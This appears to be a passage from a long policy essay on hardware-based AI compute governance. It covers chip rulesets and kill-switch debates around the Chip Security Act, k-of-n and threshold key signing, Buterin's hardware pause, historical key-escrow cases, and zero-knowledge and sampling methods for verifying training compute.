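A chip could have a baseline ruleset that always permits small-scale computing. Designers would write it into memory that no update can alter, and the chip would return to it whenever the current rules expired or a licence lapsed. The baseline might allow any group of up to 16 chips to work together at full speed. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak would perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year and would need 50 years to reach the European threshold. A university department or a newspaper could continue most of its work even if the operator disapproved.

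The drawback is that fifty such groups could together reach the threshold in one year if they pooled their results over ordinary internet connections. Better algorithms also increase what 16 chips can do, and the baseline cannot be tightened in response. Aarne and Petrie accept a similar gap in their wider plan. They expect malicious actors to find small amounts of unregistered compute, but think the system could still govern the most powerful models. If a dangerous model turns out to need little compute to train, a protected baseline also protects the people training it.

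A ratchet lets rules change in only one direction. If it allows them to loosen but never tighten, an operator who takes over the system later cannot use updates to impose new restrictions. This is easy to build when the rule is a number. If a chip's current limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, it accepts an update to 10²⁶ and rejects one to 10²⁴. It is much harder when the rules are arbitrary software, because no general procedure can determine whether one program permits everything that another permits. A designer who wants a ratchet therefore has to keep the rules simple, which gives up some of FlexHEG's flexibility.

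The drawback of a ratchet is that signers cannot reverse a mistaken loosening. If they raise a limit under commercial pressure and then discover a new danger, they cannot lower it again on any chip that has accepted the update. A ratchet also complicates security patches, because closing a loophole is itself a restriction. Officials who know they can never tighten a rule would also have good reason to start with a very strict one and loosen it slowly, if at all, which would limit the freedom to compute that the ratchet was meant to protect.

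### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill close to becoming law, would put one of the milder mechanisms in the table into wide use. It is meant to catch smugglers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025, and argues that export officials cannot keep up without technical help. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had earlier said there was no evidence of any diversion, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

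The bill has become weaker in some ways since its introduction. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) shows a July 2025 edit that extended the main deadline from 180 days to one year. The edit also required chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms rather than "outfitted with" them, which leaves more room for measures outside the chip.

On 28 June, Huizenga (2026) offered a later text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the House defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be periodic on-site audits, statements from a trusted American company that it still controls the chips, location checks through a landmark server, or another method the Secretary accepts.

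The scope is quite narrow. The text covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, applies no requirements to chips inside the United States, and does not direct the Secretary to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. These limits protect a student's laptop and an American newspaper's cluster, but not a Malaysian newspaper's cluster, because the Secretary could vary the required mechanism "by geographical region and by party" and keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user.

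Anyone singled out this way would have trouble finding out or contesting the decision, because Huizenga's text extends two provisions of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to the new powers. One keeps much of the information that export officials collect out of public view. The other exempts their decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency in court.

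Even some supporters want the records to serve a wider purpose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wants to make the register compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a future AI treaty. That may well be a good use for it, but it also shows how data meant for catching smugglers could be given a second purpose before anyone has collected it. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler who knows the date can move chips around before the inspectors arrive.

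### Does the bill ban kill switches?

Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an AI safety lobbying group's defence of the bill of that name, replies that the bill explicitly forbids all three. That overstates what the June text does. The relevant clause begins, "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to", and then lists mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (a region lock). Under this clause, Congress would not be ordering the Secretary to require a kill switch, but the clause does not plainly stop the Secretary from choosing to require one.

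The rest of the text gives the Secretary some room to try. Within two years, and then annually for three more, the Commerce Department would have to study improvements to the mechanisms. The studies would have to cover ways to prevent tampering, and any other method the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. An off-switch arguably fits that description. If the Secretary found an improvement appropriate, Commerce could require it on exported chips within another two years, without another vote in Congress.

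A court might still read the kill-switch clause as a sign that Congress did not want the Secretary to go that far. The studies must also consider costs, lost performance and new vulnerabilities, and the Secretary must prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. An early move to remote shutdown therefore looks unlikely. But the bill lets one official decide whether to go from a location check to something stronger, much as an open update channel lets whoever holds the signing key decide.

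The industry's objections are mostly about cost and trust. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* quotes a statement from the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, warning against "complex, costly, and unproven security features" that could make foreign buyers distrust American chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers a new way into systems that use the chips.

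The claim that location checks are unproven is the weakest part of the case. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, points out that engineers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. Newsroom America summarises a November report in *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, a congressman behind the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia said on 30 November it would require newer cloud companies outside the US to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). None of this shows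 that the checks would work against a skilled smuggler.

The objection about trust is stronger. A foreign hospital or ministry has good reason to dislike a US government register of its computers, even if nobody can use the register to turn them off. Fleet Intelligence doesn't remove that worry. Nvidia imposes it by contract, so the bill's limits on what the Commerce Secretary must require don't bind the company, and a later version of the software can add new functions. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) presented Fleet Intelligence to the senators as a tool against smuggling and promised to share information with the government.

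By then the bill was close to passing. Supporters had been trying since the summer to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, but as of 4 December they had not released the final text, so the June wording may have changed. Changing the kill-switch clause to read "the Secretary may not require" such mechanisms would settle the argument about it by making it the ban that the bill's supporters already say it is.

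## Can splitting the keys stop any one party from misusing the system?

The obvious way to limit an official who has too much discretion is to require other people's signatures as well. Under k-of-n approval, an action needs valid signatures from at least k of n named keyholders. If a chip accepts new firmware only with signatures from three of five governments, neither a dishonest government nor a thief with one stolen key can install new firmware alone.

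Splitting the keys also creates a risk of deadlock. If every action needs signatures from k of the n keyholders, k colluders can misuse the system, but n − k + 1 refusals block all action, because only k − 1 keyholders are left to sign. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so with a fixed group of keyholders, raising k makes misuse harder but deadlock easier.

### Five keyholders, five possible rules

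Suppose each of five keyholders has a 10% chance of becoming corrupt over some period, through bribery, coercion or hacking, and that one keyholder's corruption does not affect the others' chances. Under a three-of-five rule, misuse becomes possible when three, four or all five are corrupt:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The multipliers are 10 and 5 because there are 10 ways to pick three corrupt keyholders out of five and 5 ways to pick four. So the rule fails about 0.9% of the time. A five-of-five rule fails only if all five keyholders are corrupt, and the probability of that is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

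Keyholders may also refuse to sign something legitimate or be impossible to reach. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 10% chance of this for each keyholder, again independent of the others.

| Rule | Colluders needed for misuse | Refusals that block action | Chance of misuse | Chance of deadlock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
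| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five keyholders to approve, rather than any three, makes misuse more than 800 times rarer, but the system then deadlocks 41% of the time. In theory, adding keyholders can keep both risks low. Under a five-of-nine rule, each is about 0.09%.

### When keyholders fail together

These figures depend heavily on the keyholders acting independently, which governments are unlikely to do. If three of the five keyholders belong to an alliance and sign whatever its leading member asks them to, a three-of-five rule is no better than a single key. Its chance of misuse is 10%, the chance that the leading member is corrupt. The five-of-five rule still helps, but its chance of misuse rises from 0.001% to 0.1%.

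Shared suppliers cause the same problem even among rivals. Suppose all five governments keep their keys in the same model of signing device, and there is a 2% chance that a flaw in it exposes every key at once. The chance of misuse then cannot fall below 2% under any rule, and adding keyholders who use the same device would not help.

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, even though the wallet they emptied required several people's signatures. They had tampered with the web software that the signers used to view transactions, so they could get the signatures without stealing a key or bribing anyone. Each signer approved what looked like a routine transfer.

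Keyholders who approve firmware would face a similar risk, because they sign a hash. A government that signs without building the firmware from its source code and checking that the hashes match is trusting whoever sent it the file. If five governments sign this way, their signatures together provide about as much assurance as one engineer's word.

To avoid relying on one supplier for the hardware itself, Aarne and Petrie suggest having two blocs that distrust each other design and manufacture separate guarantee processors to the same specification. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would be useless unless the other had a matching one. The part that compares the outputs needs protection too, so each bloc might build its own enclosure, one inside the other. The cost seems bearable (in their example, overhead rises from 5% to 10% of the chip's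 price). But this is a form of two-of-two approval, so either bloc could build in a fault that locks the other's chips.

### One signature or several?

There are two ways to build k-of-n approval. In the simpler one, each keyholder has a separate key pair and the chip stores all n public keys. The chip acts once it has valid signatures from k different keyholders. Anyone who sees the approval can tell which keyholders signed.

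With a threshold signature, the group has one key pair. Each keyholder has only a share of the private key, and any k of them can together produce a single signature. The chip stores one public key and checks one signature, as it would for a single owner.

The shares are points on a line or curve. Suppose the private key is 7 and any two of three keyholders should be able to use it. A dealer picks a random line that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives the keyholders its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Two points determine a line, so any two keyholders could work out the 7. One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it can have any value at x = 0. If three keyholders must agree, the dealer uses a parabola instead. Real systems use numbers about 77 digits long and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock.

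If the keyholders had to reassemble the private key for each signature, whoever put it together could keep a copy. FROST, a protocol whose 2024 specification is on the Internet Engineering Task Force's website, avoids this. It uses Schnorr signatures, which contain a number z = r + c × s, where s is the private key, r is a random number used once, and c depends on the message. In the example, s is twice the first keyholder's share (11) minus the second's (15). The first keyholder can therefore compute one part of z from 2 × 11 and the second can compute another from −15, each adding some randomness. The parts add up to a valid z, and neither keyholder sees s. The full protocol takes two rounds of messages and is secure as long as an attacker controls fewer than k signers.

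The *FROST Interactive Explainer* points out that the result is indistinguishable from an ordinary Schnorr signature. This is a serious drawback for oversight, because if a chip installs a malicious update, nobody can tell from the signature which keyholders approved it. An outsider can't even tell whether the key was split. The dealer in the example knew the whole key. Keyholders can generate shares without a dealer, but chip owners would have to take their word that they did.

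The one real advantage of threshold signatures is that the group can issue new shares to new keyholders without changing the public key. That would suit chips like Petrie's, whose public key is fixed at the factory. But k former keyholders who kept their old shares could still sign, because the private key stays the same. Separate signatures seem better wherever the chip has room for several public keys, because a keyholder who knows its name will be on an abusive order has more reason to refuse to sign.

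### Who would approve a FlexHEG update?

In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme for changing the rules on FlexHEG chips, the keyholders, whom they call approvers, would probably be a few major states or blocs. The factory would put their public keys into each guarantee processor. Every approver would have to sign every update (an n-of-n scheme), so no state could impose a rule on the others.

If every approver must agree to a rule, the one least worried about a danger can block the rule against it. Adding approvers strengthens the protection against abuse, but it also slows every negotiation and makes it more likely that at least one approver will worry very little about a given danger. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a single seat.

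Owners might ignore an update they dislike, so each update would expire after a set time, such as three months, measured by a clock on the device. Early versions might last only a month so that bug fixes spread quickly. A chip whose update has expired would lock down, or fall back to a baseline ruleset if it has one.

Combining expiry with unanimity is dangerous because an approver could refuse to sign the next update and let every chip in the world lock unless the others gave in to its demands. Its position would be even stronger if it had secretly found a way to free its own chips from the rules.

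Aarne and Petrie therefore let a fraction of the approvers, perhaps a majority, extend the life of the current version, while changes to the rules would still need everyone's approval. This removes most of the power to blackmail, but it also makes mistakes hard to undo. If an update turns out to favour one approver, that approver can veto the repair while a majority keeps extending the flawed version.

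Extensions also let approvers cheat by double-signing. Suppose all the approvers sign a stricter update after learning of a new danger. One of them, or a small group, then secretly signs an extension of the old version as well and keeps using that version in some of its data centres. The chips there accept the extension because it is valid, and they cannot detect that a newer update exists.

There are three possible remedies, and none is complete:

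- The scheme can require more approvers for an extension. This makes secret double-signing harder, but it brings back the blackmail. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two can refuse an extension and make demands of the third.
- Chips with rollback protection can attest to the version they are running. A state could still claim that some of its chips were lost in transit when they are really in a secret data centre.
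- Each approver's private key can sit inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this to further research.

The third remedy looks most promising because it doesn't depend on finding every chip. But it works only if no copy of the key exists outside the processor, and an approver planning to cheat would try to make one.

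Weighted voting is the main alternative to unanimous approval. States would have different numbers of votes, and some large companies might even negotiate a vote. If there are 100 votes and a rule change needs 67, a state needs 34 votes to block a change by itself. A coalition with 67 votes could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival, perhaps to force the rival to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes, which would in effect restore the veto. They also see an argument for having no veto, since a supermajority could then restrain a state that had become too powerful. A state might accept such a rule if it doesn't know whether it will lead or fall behind.

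### Permission to run or an order to stop?

The rules for updates apply to every chip, but an operating licence can apply to a single owner. A chip that needs a licence stops working if the licence isn't signed, so requiring more signatures makes it easier, not harder, to disable an owner's chips.

To protect against abuse, Aarne and Petrie propose that a licence from any one of several major states be enough, so disabling a user would take agreement among all of them. With five such states, a newspaper's chips would shut down only if all five refused a licence. If all five had to sign instead, any one of them could shut the chips down by doing nothing.

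Being able to get a licence abroad is probably the best protection that key-splitting can offer a dissident or a small country. A newspaper could do this if its own government refused to sign. The government could still send the police, but it would have to do so openly and under ordinary law.

The same rule protects a reckless developer. If each state has a 10% chance of licensing a developer it should have refused, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five will. States might compete to license developers, as some countries compete to register foreign ships by offering lax rules. Theft also becomes more serious, because one stolen key can license any chip anywhere, though the thief can't use it to switch chips off.

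A designer could set different thresholds for different powers, for example requiring one of five signatures for a licence and all five for a firmware update. The update threshold matters more, since an update could rewrite the licensing rule. Ansari notes that proposals to share the power to disable chips among several jurisdictions still lack a detailed design. He thinks the main obstacle is political, because many states will not accept foreign control over whether their computers run.

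### Buterin's all-or-nothing pause

Buterin's hardware pause takes a different approach to the danger that an operator will single out one victim. In his essay *d/acc* (2025), he prefers legal liability as the first response to AI risk and offers the pause in case something more "muscular" is needed. The pause would aim to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

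Buterin proposes that industrial-scale AI hardware contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every device. The bodies would in effect sign a statement such as "week 50", and anyone with a copy of the signed statement could use it on any machine. Petrie's licence, by contrast, is for a single chip, so the authority can refuse one chip and approve another.

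The bodies might still try to send the signatures only to their friends. Buterin suggests that the hardware could also require a zero-knowledge proof (a cryptographic proof that reveals only that a statement is true) that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Once they are public, a newspaper in a hostile country can copy them from anywhere. The signatures are small enough to carry in on a memory stick.

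The design prevents an operator from using the signatures against a single company, critic or country. It also makes exemptions difficult. Buterin considers this a major advantage because he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt them from safety laws. He expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumer devices.

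The scheme is much weaker against a signatory that wants to stop everybody. All three bodies must sign every week to keep the chips running, so any one of them can force a pause by refusing. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing to sign, the chance of an unwanted pause would be 27%. A hostile government that gained control of one body could threaten data centres worldwide, including those that hospitals rely on. A two-of-three rule would reduce this danger but would let any two bodies keep the chips running over the third's objection. Buterin evidently wants the chips to stop if the system fails.

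Because the pause would affect careful developers as well as reckless ones, officials would hesitate to use it for anything short of a global emergency. Even then, it could take up to a week to reach every chip. The design also needs a clock that owners can't tamper with, because old signatures would otherwise work forever. Buterin himself says the idea has gaps and is only a stopgap. He expects that what takes a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years.

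### The Clipper chip and the root zone

Governments and internet engineers have both tried split keys in practice, with very different results.

The US government announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. It would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen in. Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government divided into two parts so that neither part alone revealed anything. One part went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department, and the other to a division of the Treasury.

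This was two-of-two approval, which would fail 1% of the time using the earlier 10% figure. But both escrow agents belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, whose requests they were supposed to check. A judge had to authorise the wiretap, but the agents released their parts of the key when investigators certified that they had the authority. Under the Justice Department's procedures, defendants couldn't have evidence thrown out on the grounds that officials had broken the escrow rules.

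The split also protected each key only until its first use. Once investigators had both parts, they could decrypt any call they had recorded from that phone, including calls from before the warrant, and it was up to them to delete the key afterwards. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could defeat the system. Each call carried a data field that investigators needed, and the chip checked it with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try fake fields until one passed the check, and then make encrypted calls that the escrowed keys could not open. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones, and officials gave up on the chip within a few years.

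The root zone is the directory of top-level internet domains, such as .com and .org. Since 2010, computers have been able to detect forged entries by checking signatures that depend on a master key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, keeps this key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, and using the key normally takes at least three of them. The volunteers come from many countries and do not work for ICANN. About four times a year, they meet to approve the signatures for the coming months in a key ceremony that follows a published script and is streamed live online.

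The volunteers hold physical keys to deposit boxes inside ICANN's buildings, not pieces of the master key. The boxes contain the smart cards that activate the devices. Someone with a drill could get at the cards, but the ceremony makes it hard to use the key without other people noticing. In April 2020, when the pandemic stopped the volunteers from travelling, several of them sent their box keys to ICANN staff. The staff then held the ceremony with only a few people in the room and approved nine months of signatures instead of three. For that ceremony, ICANN alone controlled everything needed to use the key, leaving only the public video and the records as protection.

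The root zone is better designed to resist capture, mainly because its keyholders have different employers and the public can watch them. But its job is also much easier. Nearly everyone wants the root zone signed, the same signatures serve every user, and nobody gains much from refusing to sign. A body that licensed AI chips would make decisions worth billions of dollars to the winners and losers. Even the root zone has a weakness, which is that one government's courts can reach all of it, because both sites are in the United States and ICANN is a California corporation.

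### Has anyone built this for training runs?

Another proposal would apply k-of-n approval to individual training runs. The chips would start a large run only after several named parties, such as governments or independent auditors, had signed a description of it. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. In April 2026 he rated the idea speculative and found that no prototype existed.

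Nobody seems to have built one since. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), the paper behind Petrie's licence design, had mentioned approval by several independent entities only as a possible extension. *Resourced Authority* (August 2026) sketches a design for AI systems already in use. Keyholders would periodically sign a licence, and the chip would enforce the licence's limit, up to a maximum fixed in the hardware, without contacting them. The paper observes that whoever holds the signing key is the real governing authority, and therefore calls key custody "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail". It leaves open whether the holder should be a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholders' representatives.

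The nearest thing to a working system is a software test in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (October 2026), which deals with orders to halt AI agents. The test ran 1,000 simulated orders in each of several scenarios. When an order needed two signatures and had one genuine and one forged, the software rejected it every time. It also did not count the same person's key twice. This confirms that the software counts signatures correctly, but a simulation can't test the harder problem, which is that real keyholders may be allied with each other or give in to threats.

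Ansari lists the questions to resolve in a prototype: how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, how much delay approval would add, and what happens if a signatory doesn't reply. Delay matters least, because a large training run lasts for weeks or months. Silence is harder to deal with. If it counts as refusal, one absent signatory could stop a run that needs everyone's approval. If it counts as consent, a developer could gain by keeping the request from a signatory likely to object.

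The signatories would also have to know enough about a run to judge it. A description as brief as "10²⁶ FLOP, language model" would give them little basis for a decision, while a full description would reveal the developer's trade secrets to every government with a key.

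## How little can a developer disclose and still prove compliance?

Suppose a developer tells several governments, "This training run used less than 10²⁶ FLOP." The easiest way to check is for the developer to hand over the code, the data and the model. An inspector could then estimate the total FLOP as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and rerun some of the training to confirm that the files are genuine. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the total is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the inspector would then have everything a competitor needs to copy the model.

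Ideally, the inspector would learn only that the developer's claim of compliance is true. Cryptography can in principle confirm that the developer ran the training it described and that the total compute stays below the limit, without revealing the code, the data or the model. It can't show that the developer did no further training on chips it didn't disclose.

### How can a proof hide what it proves?

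A game with two balls shows how a zero-knowledge proof works. The prover says one ball is red and the other green, but the verifier is colour-blind and suspects they are the same colour. She puts the balls behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The prover must then say whether she swapped them. They repeat this 20 times.

Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier. If the balls differ, the prover gets every answer right. Soundness means a dishonest prover almost always fails. If the balls match, the prover has to guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns only that the claim is true, so she still doesn't know which ball is red.

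In a proof about AI, the prover shows that it knows a secret w for which

C(x, w) = y

Here C is a calculation that anyone can inspect, and x and y are public values. For the FLOP claim, w would be the training records, x would be the limit and the records' hash, which the developer publishes in advance, and y would be the answer "yes". Software turns C into a long list of equations, and the proof shows that the developer has numbers that satisfy all of them.

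*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) sorts the statements that can be proved into three classes. A proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular output. A proof of training shows that every update to the model followed the declared procedure on the declared data. A proof of a property establishes one fact about the training or its result, for example that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose. Compliance with the FLOP limit is an awkward property to prove, because nobody can tell from a finished model how much compute went into training it.

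### What do the proofs cost?

Proofs are fairly quick to check but slow to make. The table gives times for several systems, including two from papers that introduced a new kind of proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) presents Kaizen, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) presents the system of the same name.

| What the proof covers | Model | Proving time |
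| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference: processing 2,048 tokens once (zkLLM) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds |
| Inference: generating text (Attestable) | 31 billion parameters | 0.019 seconds per token |
| Training: one fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens (VeriLoRA) | 7 billion parameters | 253 seconds |
| Training: the same step on a larger model (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion parameters | 327 seconds |
| Training: one full iteration (Kaizen) | VGG-11, a small image-recognition network | about 15 minutes |
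| Property: most of one 512-token check (zkLLMPoT) | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

The language-model figures are for a single Nvidia A100, except for Attestable, which used one H100, a newer Nvidia chip. Xia and colleagues measured the VeriLoRA times themselves and took the other times from the systems' developers.

Proofs of inference are becoming practical. The company Attestable reports about 20 times as many tokens per second as zkLLM achieved in 2024, on a model more than twice the size.

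Proofs of training are much further from practical use. VeriLoRA covers only fine-tuning that leaves the main model fixed and trains a small add-on. It reports that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, and Xia and colleagues measured 5,000 to 11,100 times for the 7-billion-parameter model. Even at 1,000 times, a developer would need more than 160 years to prove a two-month run on the same chips. For full training at the frontier, the usual estimate is a factor of about 500,000.

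One reason is that AI chips are fast because they use short, rounded numbers, whereas these proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers of up to about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, not just the result. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total and fits on one chip only because it handles the layers one at a time.

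Liang and colleagues avoid most of this by proving something about the finished model, so the work doesn't grow with the length of the training run. An auditor could use such a proof to check how well a model performs, but not whether its developer stayed within the FLOP limit, since two developers can reach the same score with very different amounts of compute.

### Proving a running total

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that the factor of 500,000 comes from trying to prove everything. Their design proves random samples instead:

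1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its training recipe, its data and the model's starting parameters.
2. During training, the chips hash intermediate results at every step. Separate devices on the network cables hash the traffic between machines, so the developer can't invent records for a run that never happened.
3. An auditor picks a step at random. The developer reruns it and produces a zero-knowledge proof that sampled values from the rerun match both sets of hashes.
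4. Each proof also updates a FLOP counter, F(t) = F(t − 1) + the FLOP in step t. If F(t) is above the declared maximum, the developer can't produce a valid proof.

The training procedure stays secret, which is unusual. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training normally hide the data and the model but not the procedure, even though it is often a trade secret too.

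Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of that comes from making the chips give exactly the same result on every run, which added 1.6% to 8.2% overhead in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s. The total for a frontier run is an extrapolation, and nobody has built the whole system. The researchers think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

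They think the riskiest step is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to change each parameter. They say nobody has demonstrated one for a model with even a million parameters. VeriLoRA proves backpropagation on far larger models, but only after converting the models to arithmetic that is easier to prove, which is presumably why they don't count it. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training runs spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Leading developers rely on all of these. One of the three says in *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), a grant application on the funding site Manifund, that the most likely failure is finding only protocols that are robust but too expensive, or affordable but open to attack.

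### Why 300 random checks are often enough

Sampling also works without zero-knowledge proofs. The developer divides the run into segments, saves the model's state at the end of each one, and immediately sends the verifier a hash of each segment's record. Later the verifier picks some segments at random, and for each one a checker starts from the saved state, repeats the training on the same data and compares the result with the record. The verifier already has the hashes, so the developer can't correct a false record after learning which segments the verifier picked.

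Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the arithmetic. If a fraction p of the segments is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of segments are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run, so 300 work about as well for a million segments as for ten thousand.

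Rarer cheating is harder to catch. If only 0.1% of segments are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to get back to 95%. That hardly matters for a FLOP limit, because a developer can't hide much compute in 0.1% of a run, but it is a serious problem for a rule that a single act can break. If one segment in a million contains something forbidden, 300 checks will miss it 99.97% of the time.

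Sampling also makes zero-knowledge proofs practical for running finished models. Cankaya imagines a company with 200,000 chips that serves 17 billion requests a day. At zkLLM's speed on a 13-billion-parameter model, 100 of those chips could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. If zkLLM's scaling held, each proof for a model 100 times larger would take about ten times as much compute.

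A rerun can give a slightly different result from the original because chips round after each addition, so the total depends on the order in which the numbers are added. Cankaya argues that a checker can reproduce the original result exactly if the developer records a few details, such as the chip type, the software version and how many requests the chip handled together. A cosmic ray or a bug could still cause a mismatch, so the two sides need to agree in advance how they will investigate one before anyone alleges cheating.

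### Who gets to see the rerun?

Someone has to do the rerun, and a government that did it on its own machines would see the secrets the hashes were meant to protect.

The simplest solution is to rerun the secret segment in a trusted execution environment, where the chip attests to the program it ran and the verdict. Xia and colleagues describe a system that saves hashed records during fine-tuning and reruns random samples this way. It slowed training by 11% to 36%, far less than a factor of 1,000, but for a 14-billion-parameter model it had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. Both sides also have to trust the chipmaker, and researchers have broken the protections of several commercial products.

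Cankaya's low-trust design doesn't need any chip that both sides trust. Each side relies on its own cluster of machines, and the clusters check one another's results. The design fits existing AI hardware and works as follows:

1. Devices on the cables of the developer's data centre hash all the traffic going in and out. The verifier receives the hashes and the developer keeps the data.
2. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link to a sealed room inside the data centre.
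3. The room holds at least three small clusters, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them receive the chosen data.
4. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and applies the agreed rules.
5. If the verdicts match, a short result in a fixed format leaves the room, and both sides get a copy. If they differ, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

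If there is no violation, the result might contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about. If there is one, the result could point to the hashes of the suspicious data. Both sides can inspect the optical parts that split the signals and keep them moving one way, since these parts contain no computing logic that could hide a backdoor.

Arms-control researchers have built simpler versions of this for nuclear warheads. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design, so a sealed device analyses the object's radiation and shows only a pass or a fail. The AI version is much more complicated, and nobody has assembled it. Cankaya's targets are a system that takes weeks or months to deploy and costs less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, of the hardware it monitors. Some information could still leak. The verifier's cluster could be rigged to give a wrong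 verdict, and the resulting disagreement would reveal one bit. The two sides would therefore agree on how many faults to tolerate.

A hostile verifier can do little with this system. It can't read the data or stop a chip, and if both sides have to sign each checking program, it can't change the checks by itself. But Cankaya designed the system for rival states and treats each government and its companies as one party. A company has much less protection if its own government turns hostile, because the government could order it to sign a new program. The records cover every request and can be checked long afterward, so the new program could search months of customers' conversations for criticism of a minister. Even if it returned only a list of hashes, the government would then know which conversations to demand.

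### How would anyone find undeclared compute?

All these methods check the records that a developer provides. A developer could pass every check on a declared run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and do another 5 × 10²⁵ on the same model somewhere else.

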